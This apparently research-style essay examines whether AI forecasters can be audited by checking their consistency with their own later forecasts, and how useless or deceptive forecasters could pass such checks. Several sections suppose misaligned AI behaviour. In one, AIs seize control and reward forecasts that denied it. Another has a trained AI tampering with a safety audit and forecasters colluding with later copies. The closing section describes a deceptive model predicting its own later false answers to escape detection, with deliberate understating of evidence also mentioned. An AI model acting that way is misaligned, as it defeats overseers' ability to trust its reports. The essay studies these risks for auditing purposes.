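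Training the model on these rewards may correct the bias more slowly than Arun expects. Although every biased forecast misses the next one, each miss is small. The August forecast is six points too high and the September forecast is four points too high, so comparing them reveals only two points of bias. If news typically moves forecasts by ten points a month, measuring that two-point gap with a standard error of one point takes about 100 unrelated questions.

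Fewer and longer links would reduce the total bias, but each link has to be short enough for its reward to affect the model's forecast. Giving only some of the rewards would save effort, and Arun thinks it might work almost as well. But it would give any lean more influence. If the developer gives each reward with probability one half, the Brier bias per link doubles from $b/2$ to $b$.

### Who controls the reward and the measurement

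Suppose a developer uses the chain to predict whether AIs will seize control from humans before 2035. If the AIs do, they may also control the rewards, and they might reward forecasts that said "no". A final forecast of 0% would then be rewarded whether or not the takeover happened, and a model that foresaw this would answer 0% in every earlier forecast too.

Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any loss of control. A developer could also ask for forecasts of an early warning sign, such as the first failures of the measures that keep AIs under control. That sign has to come early enough that the last model in the chain doesn't expect rewards from the new rulers within the period it cares about.

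Even a developer who keeps control of the rewards might measure the wrong thing. Arun imagines asking a forecaster which auditing technique will be best at detecting misaligned AIs. The developer judges the techniques on test models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Even if its whole chain of forecasts is consistent, the forecaster then earns its reward by predicting which technique works best on the test models, and that technique may miss real misalignment.

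### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it describes. In one of Arun's scenarios, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides it would lose too much by being the only cautious one, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

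A scoring rule can favour such forecasts. Suppose that if the system announces a 90% chance of a race, the companies' reactions make the chance 90%, and if it announces 40%, they make it 40%. Both forecasts would be calibrated. But the expected Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for the first and $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ for the second, and lower is better, so the system scores better by announcing 90%. Its record would look excellent, and neither a temporal check nor a comparison with outcomes would show that it had influenced events.

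The chain doesn't remove this incentive. If an August forecast sways voters, an honest September forecast will reflect the change, and the August model will earn a reward for predicting a movement that it caused. The problem gets worse if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

Researchers have proposed asking what would happen in a world without the forecasting system, or building models that ignore the effect of their predictions on other people's behaviour. Arun says that both ideas have problems and would need changes to work here. A developer could keep each forecast secret until the event resolves, but then nobody could use it to make a decision.

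### Using the forecasts as targets

Developers might use the forecasts to train another AI, for example by rewarding it when the forecaster predicts it will pass a future safety audit. Arun warns that this could teach the second AI to tamper with the audit. The forecaster might also cooperate with its later copies to make rewards easier to earn, though he is unsure how serious that risk is.

Redwood Research still lists chained forecasts as a possible way to get more useful work from fitness-seekers, but recommends that long-term incentives make up less than half of the total. A model that responds to distant rewards could become easier for outsiders to manipulate, and cheating on a long-term measurement could do more damage than cheating on a short-term one.

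One commenter on the proposal had the more basic worry that it seemed to build a far-sighted system out of a short-sighted one. Myopia is useful for safety because a myopic AI doesn't make long-term plans. The scheme need not give the forecaster long-term goals, since the reward for each answer still comes within a month. But a system that used the forecasts to choose its actions could pursue such goals. The worry is therefore strongest when the forecasts serve as training targets or guide an AI's actions, and weaker when people use them as advice.

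### Why not train on events that have already happened?

Another commenter asked why developers should wait for the future when they could train the model by pastcasting and reward its answers immediately. Developers could cover longer periods by starting from an older collection of training text.

*OpenForecaster* uses events that happened after the model's cut-off because questions about the real future would take weeks or longer to give useful feedback. Mantic trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about events between August 2024 and December 2025, all after the model's cut-off. On a separate set of Metaculus questions, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model scored slightly higher than the best general models in the comparison, which included Gemini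 3 Pro and GPT-5.

A reply to the comment pointed to Mantic's work but doubted that it solved the problem of myopic fitness-seekers. For Requiem's three-month election forecast, training on past events seems simpler, because the developer can reward accuracy at that range right away. But Mantic's questions covered 17 months, and training on nine-year forecasts would require a model with no knowledge of events after about 2017. Also, a model that recognizes that a question is about the real future may conclude that no outcome-based reward will arrive in time, and go back to writing what looks convincing.

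The missing experiment could also use past events. A developer could train a small model as in the Requiem story, rewarding its short forecasts by outcomes and its long ones by how good they look. On past questions the model hasn't seen, one copy would make a three-month forecast directly. Another would be told how the rewards work, then make the same forecast as the first link of a chain. If the method works, the second copy's first forecasts should have better Brier scores than the first copy's, even before the developer trains it on the chain.

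## Which useless forecasters pass the check?

A model's forecasts can agree with its later ones even if they contain no information about the future. The easiest way to pass the check is to never change an answer. A model can also pass if the questions are worded so loosely that no later answer contradicts an earlier one, or if it revises its forecasts less than the news warrants, which keeps the gaps between them small.

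### The constant forecaster

Suppose 30% of the questions in an audit resolve "yes", and a model forecasts 30% for every question on every date. Its average revision is zero, and it also passes the movement test because its forecasts never move and its uncertainty never falls.

The model still passes both tests if the auditor enters the outcomes as the last forecasts. Then 30% of the forecasts rise by 70 points and 70% fall by 30, so the average change is zero. Movement at that step averages 0.21, which equals the fall in uncertainty. As the first section noted, such a forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

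Forecasting 50% on every question doesn't even require the base rate. If 30% of questions resolve "yes", the model's last revision, from 50% to the outcome, averages −20 points, so the simplest test catches it once outcomes are in. The movement test still misses it, as it misses any revision that starts from exactly 50%. If the auditor had worded a random half of the questions in the negative, about half of all the questions would resolve "yes" and the average revision would be close to zero, so the simplest test would probably miss the model too.

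The slope test gives no result for a model that always answers 50%. The Martingale Score that He and colleagues use divides by the spread of the earlier forecasts, which is zero here, so the slope is zero divided by zero. An auditor shouldn't record that as a pass. If elicitation noise makes the model's answers vary slightly around 50%, the slope is defined but is about −1, which looks like drastic overreaction. Splitting each date's answers into halves removes this bias and brings the slope back to about zero, so the model passes.

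A constant forecaster can also give different answers to different kinds of question, such as 5% for every coup and 60% for every incumbent's re-election. Its earlier forecasts then vary across questions, and its slope is exactly zero. This model ignores all new information and gets the ideal score, even though He and colleagues describe a higher score as a sign of weaker responsiveness to new information.

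### The vague forecaster

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether disease will "seriously disrupt" the banana trade before 2035. In October 2026 the model forecasts 60%, interpreting the phrase to mean that exports fall by at least 10% in some year. A year later the disease has spread, and such a fall has become 85% likely. But the model now interprets "seriously disrupt" to mean that Cavendish bananas no longer make up most exports, and it forecasts 60% for that. Both forecasts may be reasonable under their respective interpretations, and the revision between them is zero.

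Fixed resolution criteria prevent this. If the question specifies a fall of at least 10% by weight from one calendar year to the next, and names the source of the figures, the second forecast has to be 85%. The table then includes a 25-point revision, which the tests can use.

The criteria also have to be set before the first forecast, and whoever resolves the question shouldn't see the forecasts. Otherwise a grader can call almost anything a serious disruption when the model said 80%, and the vague forecaster will even get a good Brier score.

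Requiring precise wording means discarding some questions. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o check more than 500 questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold, for clarity and precision, among other things, and 242 passed. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos dropped questions that Metaculus had marked as ambiguous, along with some whose criteria changed after publication. Some of the discarded questions may be the ones that people most want answered.

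### The sluggish forecaster

Suppose a model's forecast starts at 50%, and evidence arrives that should move it to 90% or 10% with equal probability. A model that underreacts to evidence might move its forecast only halfway, to 70% or 30%.

Its first revision shows no error. The revision averages zero because the rises and falls cancel. Movement is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. The result doesn't depend on starting at 50%, because if the correct revision averages zero from every starting point, half of it does too, so the slope is also zero.

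An auditor who simply measured disagreement would prefer the sluggish model. Its squared revision is 0.04, while the rational forecaster's is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

The fault appears at the next revision. If the model then catches up, every 70% forecast rises by 20 points and every 30% forecast falls by 20. If the outcome arrives first, events forecast at 70% happen 90% of the time, so the last revision averages +20 points for them and −20 for events forecast at 30%. These revisions cancel in the overall average, so the auditor has to compare each revision with the earlier forecast or with the revision before it.

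The table shows what the tests report. For the sluggish model's next revision, it assumes that the model catches up.

| Forecaster | Average revision | Slope against earlier forecast | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty | Once outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everything | 0 | Undefined | Undefined (both zero) | Calibrated, no discrimination |
| 50% for everything | 0 | Undefined | Undefined (both zero) | Calibrated only if half resolve "yes", no discrimination |
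| Vague, repeating its answers | 0 | 0 | Undefined (both zero) | Depends on the grader |
| Sluggish, first revision | 0 | 0 (if starting forecasts vary) | 1 | Too close to 50% |
| Sluggish, next revision | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | Calibrated after catching up |
| Rational, first revision | 0 | 0 (if starting forecasts vary) | 1 | Calibrated, good discrimination |

The sluggish forecaster is still useful. Before it catches up, its expected Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the rational forecaster and 0.25 for a model that stays at 50%. Moving halfway to the rational forecast therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. But if the developer rewards small revisions, that reward encourages the model to stop there.

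### Why the size of revisions is the wrong thing to penalize

By the algebra behind temporal-difference learning, the expected squared revision is the square of the predictable revision plus a variance. Under the martingale property, the predictable revision must be zero, but the variance need not be, because it comes from the model's response to things it couldn't have known. For the rational forecaster in the example, the predictable revision is zero, so the expected squared revision of 0.16 comes entirely from learning. When the sluggish model catches up from 70%, its squared revision of 0.04 is entirely predictable.

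A penalty on the total squared change therefore penalizes a model for learning. It also favors spreading a response over several dates. The penalty for a 40-point move is 0.16 in one step, 0.08 in two equal steps and 0.04 in four. A model that never changes its forecast gets no penalty. Temporal-difference learning avoids these problems by holding the later forecast fixed.

### Where small revisions are worth having

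In business forecasting, keeping revisions small can be valuable in itself. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: A Stability-Aware Metric for Multi-Horizon Forecasting*, give the example of a planner ordering stock for June. The June forecast is 10,000 units in January, rises to 14,000 in February and falls to 9,500 in March, when the planner may be unable to cancel an order placed in February.

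Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a similar case. A trader orders a perishable product and can change the order twice, at rising cost. Average demand is about 20 units. Two forecasters are equally accurate, each off by an average of four units at first, then two, then one. The stable forecaster stays on the same side of the right answer, while the other switches sides each time. The trader earned 0.8% to 3.5% more with the stable forecaster when ordering early, but the same with either when placing a single order at the end.

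But the stable forecaster's revisions are easy to predict, because a fall of one unit always follows a fall of two. A trader who noticed this could reach the right average demand, which the forecaster never does, by applying the first revision a second time. The unstable forecaster's revisions are just as predictable. The simulation therefore shows that one predictable pattern costs less than another, but it includes no forecaster with unpredictable revisions for comparison.

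Van Belle and colleagues also trained a neural network on a weighted mixture of forecast error and the size of revisions. On 48,000 monthly series from business and economics, a 5% weight on revisions made the revisions 13% smaller and raised the error by only 0.1%. A weight of 87.5% made the revisions 95.5% smaller and raised the error by 47%. Repeating the first forecast for each month did better than the 87.5% weight on both measures, with no revisions and 29% more error.

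For daily sales of Walmart products, forecast up to two weeks ahead, never revising the forecasts raised the error by only 4.3%. How much ignoring news raises the error depends on how much there is to learn. A stability score can't measure this increase, because a forecaster that never revises always gets a perfect score.

A light penalty probably does little harm because some revisions are just noise. Ma and colleagues trained simple statistical models on a score that combines accuracy with stability. For a typical series, the variance among forecasts of the same hour fell by about 16%. The squared error rose by 3.9% for forecasts one hour ahead but fell by up to 6% for longer ones. These gains in accuracy may not come from stability, because the new score also covered accuracy up to 24 hours ahead, while the standard training covered only the next hour.

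Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes justified and unjustified revisions alike. If a cold spell raises demand for winter clothing, a forecaster that revises its forecast in response gets the same penalty as one that revises for no reason. They see stability mainly as a way to choose between forecasts of similar accuracy.

Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Forking-Sequences*, tried to penalize only harmful revisions. Their measure, *Excess Volatility*, compares the distance a forecast moved with the error it removed. For a median forecast that goes from $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_2$ when the outcome is $y$, it equals

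$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,|\hat{y}_2 - \hat{y}_1| - \big(|y - \hat{y}_1| - |y - \hat{y}_2|\big)\Big].$$

Potosnak and colleagues give the example of a heat wave that should raise a forecast of electricity demand from 45 to 65 gigawatts. If demand does reach 65, that revision scores zero, the best possible score, while overshooting to 75 scores 10. But stopping at 55 also scores zero, and so does staying at 45, which could leave a city without enough power. The measure penalizes overreaction, but not forecasters that revise too little or never revise at all. The researchers also report accuracy, which is the only protection against this.

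Forecasters have long smoothed their forecasts for the benefit of customers. According to Van Belle and colleagues, one forecaster told Nordhaus that more accurate but jumpy forecasts would drive his customers crazy. Planners who dislike sudden changes could instead take the unsmoothed forecast, so that they still learn about the heat wave, and include the cost of changing an order in their own decision.

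### Tests that these forecasters fail

A constant forecaster fails if the auditor tests discrimination on resolved questions, because it gives the same probability to events that happen and events that don't. A forecaster that gives one answer for every coup and another for every election can pass that test, so the auditor should measure discrimination within each category and check that it improves from the first forecast to the last. Discrimination alone won't catch the sluggish model, which ranks events as well as the rational one does. But as its forecasts rise by 40 points, the share of events that happen rises by 80, from 10% to 90%, so a line predicting outcomes from its forecasts has a slope of two instead of one.

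This remedy brings back the wait that the temporal check was meant to avoid, except on questions that resolve soon.

An auditor can get a quicker answer by planting evidence that should move the model's forecast by a known amount. In an invented case that starts at 50%, a report from an inspector who is right 90% of the time should move the forecast to 90%, and the opposite report should move it to 10%. The constant forecaster stays at 50%, and the sluggish one moves only to 70% or 30%. A report from an inspector who is right only half the time should leave the forecast at 50%.

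The test also needs a neutral document as a control. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that models' forecasts follow a planted false article, and that the mere presence of a new document causes about a third of the effect. A model that changes its forecast after reading a document may therefore be accepting whatever it reads rather than responding to good evidence.

When the news is real and its reliability isn't stated, an auditor can use the Metaculus crowd's revisions as the standard, as Yuan, Ding and Vlachos do in EvolveCast. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that news might have arrived, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. They didn't score models against the outcome because that would penalize reasonable uncertainty. But crowds can also be slow to revise, as the basketball bettors on Kalshi were,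 and a model that matches a slow crowd will pass. A model that never revises also gets credit for every question on which the crowd's forecast didn't change.

A developer who trains a model on some consistency rules can hold out others for the auditor to test. Paleka and colleagues note that a model could pass their rules for paraphrases, opposites and expected evidence by forecasting 50% for every question. Such a model would pass seven of their ten rules and fail the three that require multiplying probabilities or adding up separate parts. For example, if a strike is 50% likely, and a strike would make a shortage 50% likely, the chance of both is 25%, but the model's forecast would be 50%.

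Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent. Their program wrote related questions, collected the model's forecasts for them, and adjusted the forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved consistency on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. Even on the same rule, contradictions can remain. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Adjusting each question together with its own paraphrase moves the first two forecasts to about 55% and 65%, which are still ten points apart.

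Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the rules for each question at random, or having a second model write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. For a temporal check, the auditor could also keep the forecast dates and some types of question secret. Every additional rule or date requires more forecasts, which is expensive, so Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions of their program.

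## Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

Useless forecasters can pass consistency checks, but developers rarely try to build them. Among the language models researchers have compared, those that contradict themselves less have usually been more accurate. But nearly all of this evidence comes from logical checks, and there is less evidence that making a given model more consistent makes it more accurate.

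### What removing a contradiction guarantees

A theorem partly answers this question for logical checks. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved that whenever a set of forecasts breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them gets a better total score however events turn out. This is true of the Brier score and every other continuous proper scoring rule.

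In the election example from the first section, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Moving both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction and lowers the sum of the two squared errors in every case:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
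| Anything else | 0.410 | 0.405 |

One of the two forecasts can still get worse, but the theorem guarantees that the other then improves by more.

The guaranteed gain is small. Under the Brier score, if the repair makes the smallest possible changes, the sum of squared errors falls by at least the sum of the squared changes. The forecasts here were ten points out of order, so the guaranteed reduction is $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$. For forecasts two points out of order, it is 0.0002.

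Predd and colleagues also proved that no consistent set of forecasts beats another consistent set in every case. One model might give an event 40% and its opposite 60%, while another gives them 80% and 20%. Both are consistent, and which did better depends on the outcome. The theorem concerns forecasts made at one time, so it doesn't cover revisions.

### Ten logical checks

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues measured the consistency and accuracy of 15 forecasters they had built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024.

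To compare violations of different rules, they imagined a trader who bets against the model's forecasts. The bettor in Andrews and Sarkar's study traded at fixed prices, but here each trade moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from $p$ to $q$ earns $\ln(q/p)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a model gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another wording of the same question. The trader's best plan is to move both prices to 55.5%:

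| Trade | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first price from 70% | −23.21 cents | +39.43 cents |
| Raise the second price from 40% | +32.75 cents | −29.89 cents |
| Total | +9.54 cents | +9.54 cents |

The violation is therefore 9.5 cents, the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Paleka and colleagues counted any violation of one cent or more as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite miss the required total of 100% by ten points, which is a violation of one cent, while forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss by ten points but give a violation of almost six cents.

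Their second measure compares the size of a violation with the random error they would expect from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Logical rule | Site questions, trader's profit | Site questions, random error | News questions, trader's profit | News questions, random error |
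|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| The chance of two events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Expected evidence, the rule from the supermarket example, is the closest of the ten to the martingale property. On the same site questions, its correlation with accuracy was 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with the other, and on news questions it was about zero. The study therefore gives little reason to think that forecasters who follow this rule more closely are more accurate, and it didn't test real revisions.

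The correlations for all ten rules together are more encouraging, but they come from few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, and several of the rest were the same model with and without written reasoning. Even with 15 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8.

### General ability as a common cause

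A more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, but with so few forecasters, the gap between 0.49 and 0.38 on the news questions could easily be chance.

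A cleaner test is to change a model's consistency and leave its ability alone. Paleka and colleagues did this with the repair program described in the previous section, which they call ArbitrageForecaster. It replaces the model's forecasts with the prices that the imagined trader would choose. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds of repair:

| Rule used for the repair | Average violation of that rule before | Average violation after | Brier score |
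|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 0.185 |
| An event and its opposite | 3.6 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases | 1.3 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 1.5 cents | 0.7 cents | 0.173 |

The first repair removed about nine tenths of the violations but made the forecasts less accurate. It also more than doubled the violations of the multiplication rule, from 6.2 to 13.1 cents. One possible reason is that the repair averages the model's forecast with the one implied by its answer to the opposite question, and models may answer negated questions badly. A perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on a set of questions and on their negations, but when Yuan and colleagues later tested GPT-5.1, it scored 0.152 on their original questions and 0.176 on the negated versions.

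The other two repairs improved accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues don't consider the gains reliable. They had expected the most from the expected-evidence rule, because each round brings a related question into the forecast. One round gave a score of 0.172, and three more rounds did not improve it. The gain might come from thinking about a related question rather than from consistency. They suggest testing this by comparing the repaired forecasts with those of a model that only considers the related questions before it answers.

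They also released 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can use these now to test a model's logical consistency. Once the questions resolve, researchers who saved forecasts from 2024 can check whether the most consistent models were the most accurate over several years, which will be a more informative test.

### A check that uses common sense

More recently, FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compared nine research agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The agents were pastcasting, using a frozen copy of the web for their searches. FutureSearch offers customers its own AI forecaster, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

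In this check, which is not temporal, a reviewing model searches for groups of an agent's forecasts that fit together badly and changes them, even if they break no rule of probability. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Both forecasts could be right, but together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria. The reviewer works in date order, so it only uses questions the agent could already have seen. An agent's inconsistency is the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer changes its forecasts.

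The reviewer moved the Opus 5 agent's forecasts by 0.96 points per question and the Claude Sonnet 5 agent's by 2.04. The Opus 5 agent was also the most accurate of the nine agents, and the Sonnet 5 agent was the least accurate. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 26 differed significantly in consistency and 22 in Brier score.

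Telling good forecasters apart by scoring them against outcomes takes many questions, so a substitute that needs fewer would be valuable. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), two leading agents differed by only 0.0005 in average score on about 1,900 questions, far too little to rank them. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, and each forecast costs about a dollar.

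A measure can separate more pairs of agents because it is more precise, without being related to accuracy. Average answer length, for example, might separate all 36 pairs. The rank correlation is better evidence, but its margin of error is wide with only nine agents, and some of the nine are the same model in different software. General ability could also explain the correlation, as in the earlier study.

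Unlike a purely logical check, the reviewer needs knowledge of the world, for example to recognize that an invasion of Austria is unlikely. Its changes therefore partly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's own opinions. If those opinions are good, accurate agents will need fewer changes even if consistency has no value in itself. FutureSearch could test this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones. If those changes predicted accuracy just as well, the original measure would not be about consistency.

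Memorized outcomes could also produce the correlation. They would make a model's forecasts both accurate and consistent, because real outcomes never contradict one another. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, and the benchmark's questions cover May and June. FutureSearch tested for leaks in several ways and found none, but still treats this agent's position as provisional.

The repaired forecasts scored better for all nine agents. The gains ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four were statistically significant. Agents whose forecasts needed larger changes generally gained more, as one would expect if inconsistency had reduced their accuracy. But a second opinion from a capable reviewer could have the same effect.

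FutureSearch considers consistency the best current signal of which agents to trust on questions that resolve too late to guide development, although it wouldn't rely on any single number for forecasts decades ahead. But the questions it tested resolved within weeks or months, and forecasters' accuracy rankings can change even over that range. In FutureSearch's other study, two versions of an Opus 4.8 agent with different software were equally accurate on questions 30 days ahead, but one was clearly worse at 60 days.

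### Where the accuracy gain comes from

The best causal evidence on logical checks comes from Yuan and colleagues. They trained a small model to revise the forecasts of a larger one, GPT-5.1, rewarding it for accuracy and penalizing contradictions. For each question, the small model reads a group of about seven related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each. The group includes questions about the opposite event and about a chain of broader and narrower events.

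On 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. The table gives changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Totals" covers rules such as the probabilities of an event and its opposite adding up to 100%, and "order" covers chains of broader and narrower events.

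| Method | Brier score | Violations, totals | Violations, order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest changes that remove all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove all contradictions | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

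Dropping the penalty for contradictions made the model much less consistent but left it just as accurate. Withholding GPT-5.1's reasoning left the model almost as consistent but removed most of the gain in accuracy. The gain therefore came mainly from training on outcomes with the reasoning available. Related questions weren't essential either, since the small model's Brier score still improved by 8.9% when it instead read ten separate GPT-5.1 answers to the same question.

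In the last row, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction and became less accurate. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that at least one consistent set of forecasts does better. The theorem also covers the total score over the whole group, whereas these Brier scores cover only the original questions.

Yuan and colleagues also value consistency apart from accuracy, because forecasts that contradict each other are hard to use in a decision. Their full method is the best in the table for someone who wants both accuracy and consistency, but its penalty for contradictions did not measurably improve accuracy.

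### How real evidence exposes a wrong starting point

None of these three comparisons used a temporal check. He and colleagues did link predictable revisions to worse Brier scores, but their models received no new evidence between forecasts. When new evidence arrives, a temporal check can find a kind of error that logical checks miss.

Suppose a model gives each of many bills a 40% chance of becoming law, when the right figure is 80%. Some time before the vote, committee chairs endorse two thirds of the bills that will become law and one third of those that won't. The model knows these endorsement rates and uses them correctly.

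Its forecast of 40% corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. An endorsement doubles the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. The lack of one halves them to 1 to 3, or 25%. The model expects an endorsement with probability

$$0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 47\%,$$

and the average of 57% and 25% with weights of 47% and 53% is 40%. The model therefore satisfies the expected-evidence rule exactly. It can satisfy every other logical rule too, for example by giving each bill a 60% chance of failing.

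In reality, 80% of the bills pass, so the share with an endorsement is

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 60\%.$$

The model's later forecasts then average $0.6 \times 57.1\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 44.3\%$. This is an upward drift of about four points, which the martingale test can detect.

How much drift appears depends on how informative the news is. Let $p$ be the model's forecast and $\pi$ the right probability. Let $a$ be the model's average later forecast for events that will happen, and $b$ its average for events that won't. By the model's own reckoning the average later forecast is $pa + (1-p)b$, which equals $p$. The real average is $\pi a + (1-\pi)b$. Subtracting one from the other gives

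$$\text{drift} = (\pi - p)(a - b).$$

The first factor is the model's error, here 40 points. For a model that reads evidence correctly, the second factor equals the share of its uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, that it expects the news to remove. An endorsement decision removes 10.7% of the uncertainty on average and exposes 10.7% of the error. More signals of the same strength expose more of it:

| Independent signals received | Average forecast |
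|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 10 | 64% |
| Outcome known | 80% |

Detecting the drift takes many questions. After one signal, individual revisions are about 16 points in either direction, so a drift of four points equals two standard errors only after roughly 54 unrelated bills. Four bills would be enough if the auditor had their outcomes. The auditor can also score the model's 47% forecast of an endorsement directly, since that question resolves early and the correct probability is 60%.

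Errors in opposite directions can cancel out here too, so the auditor should also group the bills by their first forecast.

### When the model also misreads the evidence

A second mistake can hide the first. Suppose the model still starts at 40% but discounts good news, so that an endorsement moves it only to 50%. Without an endorsement it falls to 25% as before. Endorsements come 60% of the time, so its later forecasts average

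$$0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 40\%,$$

and the drift disappears. The bills it now puts at 50% really have an 89% chance of passing, and those it puts at 25% have a 67% chance.

This model's beliefs are also logically consistent. Its only error is to think that an endorsement is 1.5 times as likely for a bill that will pass as for one that will fail, when it is actually twice as likely. The model correctly puts the overall chance of an endorsement at 60%, so scoring its forecasts of the news wouldn't reveal the error either. If a second signal of the same kind arrived and the model misread it in the same way, the average forecast would rise by only about 0.02 points, too little for any realistic audit to detect.

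One mistaken assumption can make a model's forecasts consistent but wrong. A model that underestimates how often legislatures pass bills will give every bill too low a probability, and if it also treats endorsements as mere politeness, news of them won't correct its forecasts. FutureSearch argues that being consistent but wrong takes effort, since each forecast has to look reasonable by itself and all of them have to be wrong in a coordinated way, but a shared assumption can coordinate the errors without any effort. A model could also understate the evidence deliberately, which would have the same effect on the check as an ordinary misunderstanding.

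To find the second mistake, an auditor needs a way to judge the strength of evidence without relying on the model. Past records can show how much more often endorsements go to bills that pass than to bills that fail. The auditor can also plant evidence of known strength, as in the previous section, to test whether the model discounts good news in general. If neither is possible, the auditor can find the error only once the bills pass or fail.

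## Could a deceptive model stay consistent with its own later forecasts?

A temporal check compares a model's forecasts only with its own later forecasts. If a deceptive model can predict the false forecast it will give later, it can give that forecast from the start. Its revisions will then average zero, and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

For this to work over many years, four things have to be true:

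1. The model aims to mislead people about the event.
2. It can predict, at least on average, what it will say at later dates.
3. The instances (separately running copies) that answer at those dates share the aim.
4. No outcome exposes the false account along the way.

### Telling people what they will come to believe

A model can give misleading answers even without the first of these. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and its developers train an added part, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what is actually happening. The reporter could become a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both give the same answers in every case that people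 can judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. If people sometimes judge wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

One of their examples can also show what a temporal check would detect. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. A guard thinks there is a 1% chance that the vault succeeds, and a 1% chance that it tampers with its own camera so that the diamond only looks safe. But some of the vault's plans contain a harmless-looking step that only the AI knows makes tampering 49% likely. Under such a plan, the camera shows the diamond about half the time, and a guard who sees it on camera thinks a real defence and tampering are equally likely.

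Here are three ways a model might answer when asked how likely the diamond is to be safe:

| What the model reports | Before the footage | Footage shows the diamond | Footage shows no diamond | Average after the footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own forecast | 1% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| What the guard believes at the time | 1% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| What the guard will believe in the end | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

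A model that repeats the guard's current opinion fails the check, because its answers rise by 24 points on average. A model that predicts the guard's final opinion passes as easily as the honest one. As the section on training showed, forecasts of any quantity $Z$ that becomes known later satisfy the martingale property, and here $Z$ is what the guard ends up believing. When the model's final forecast is 50%, the diamond is there only 2% of the time, but someone has to open the vault to find this error.

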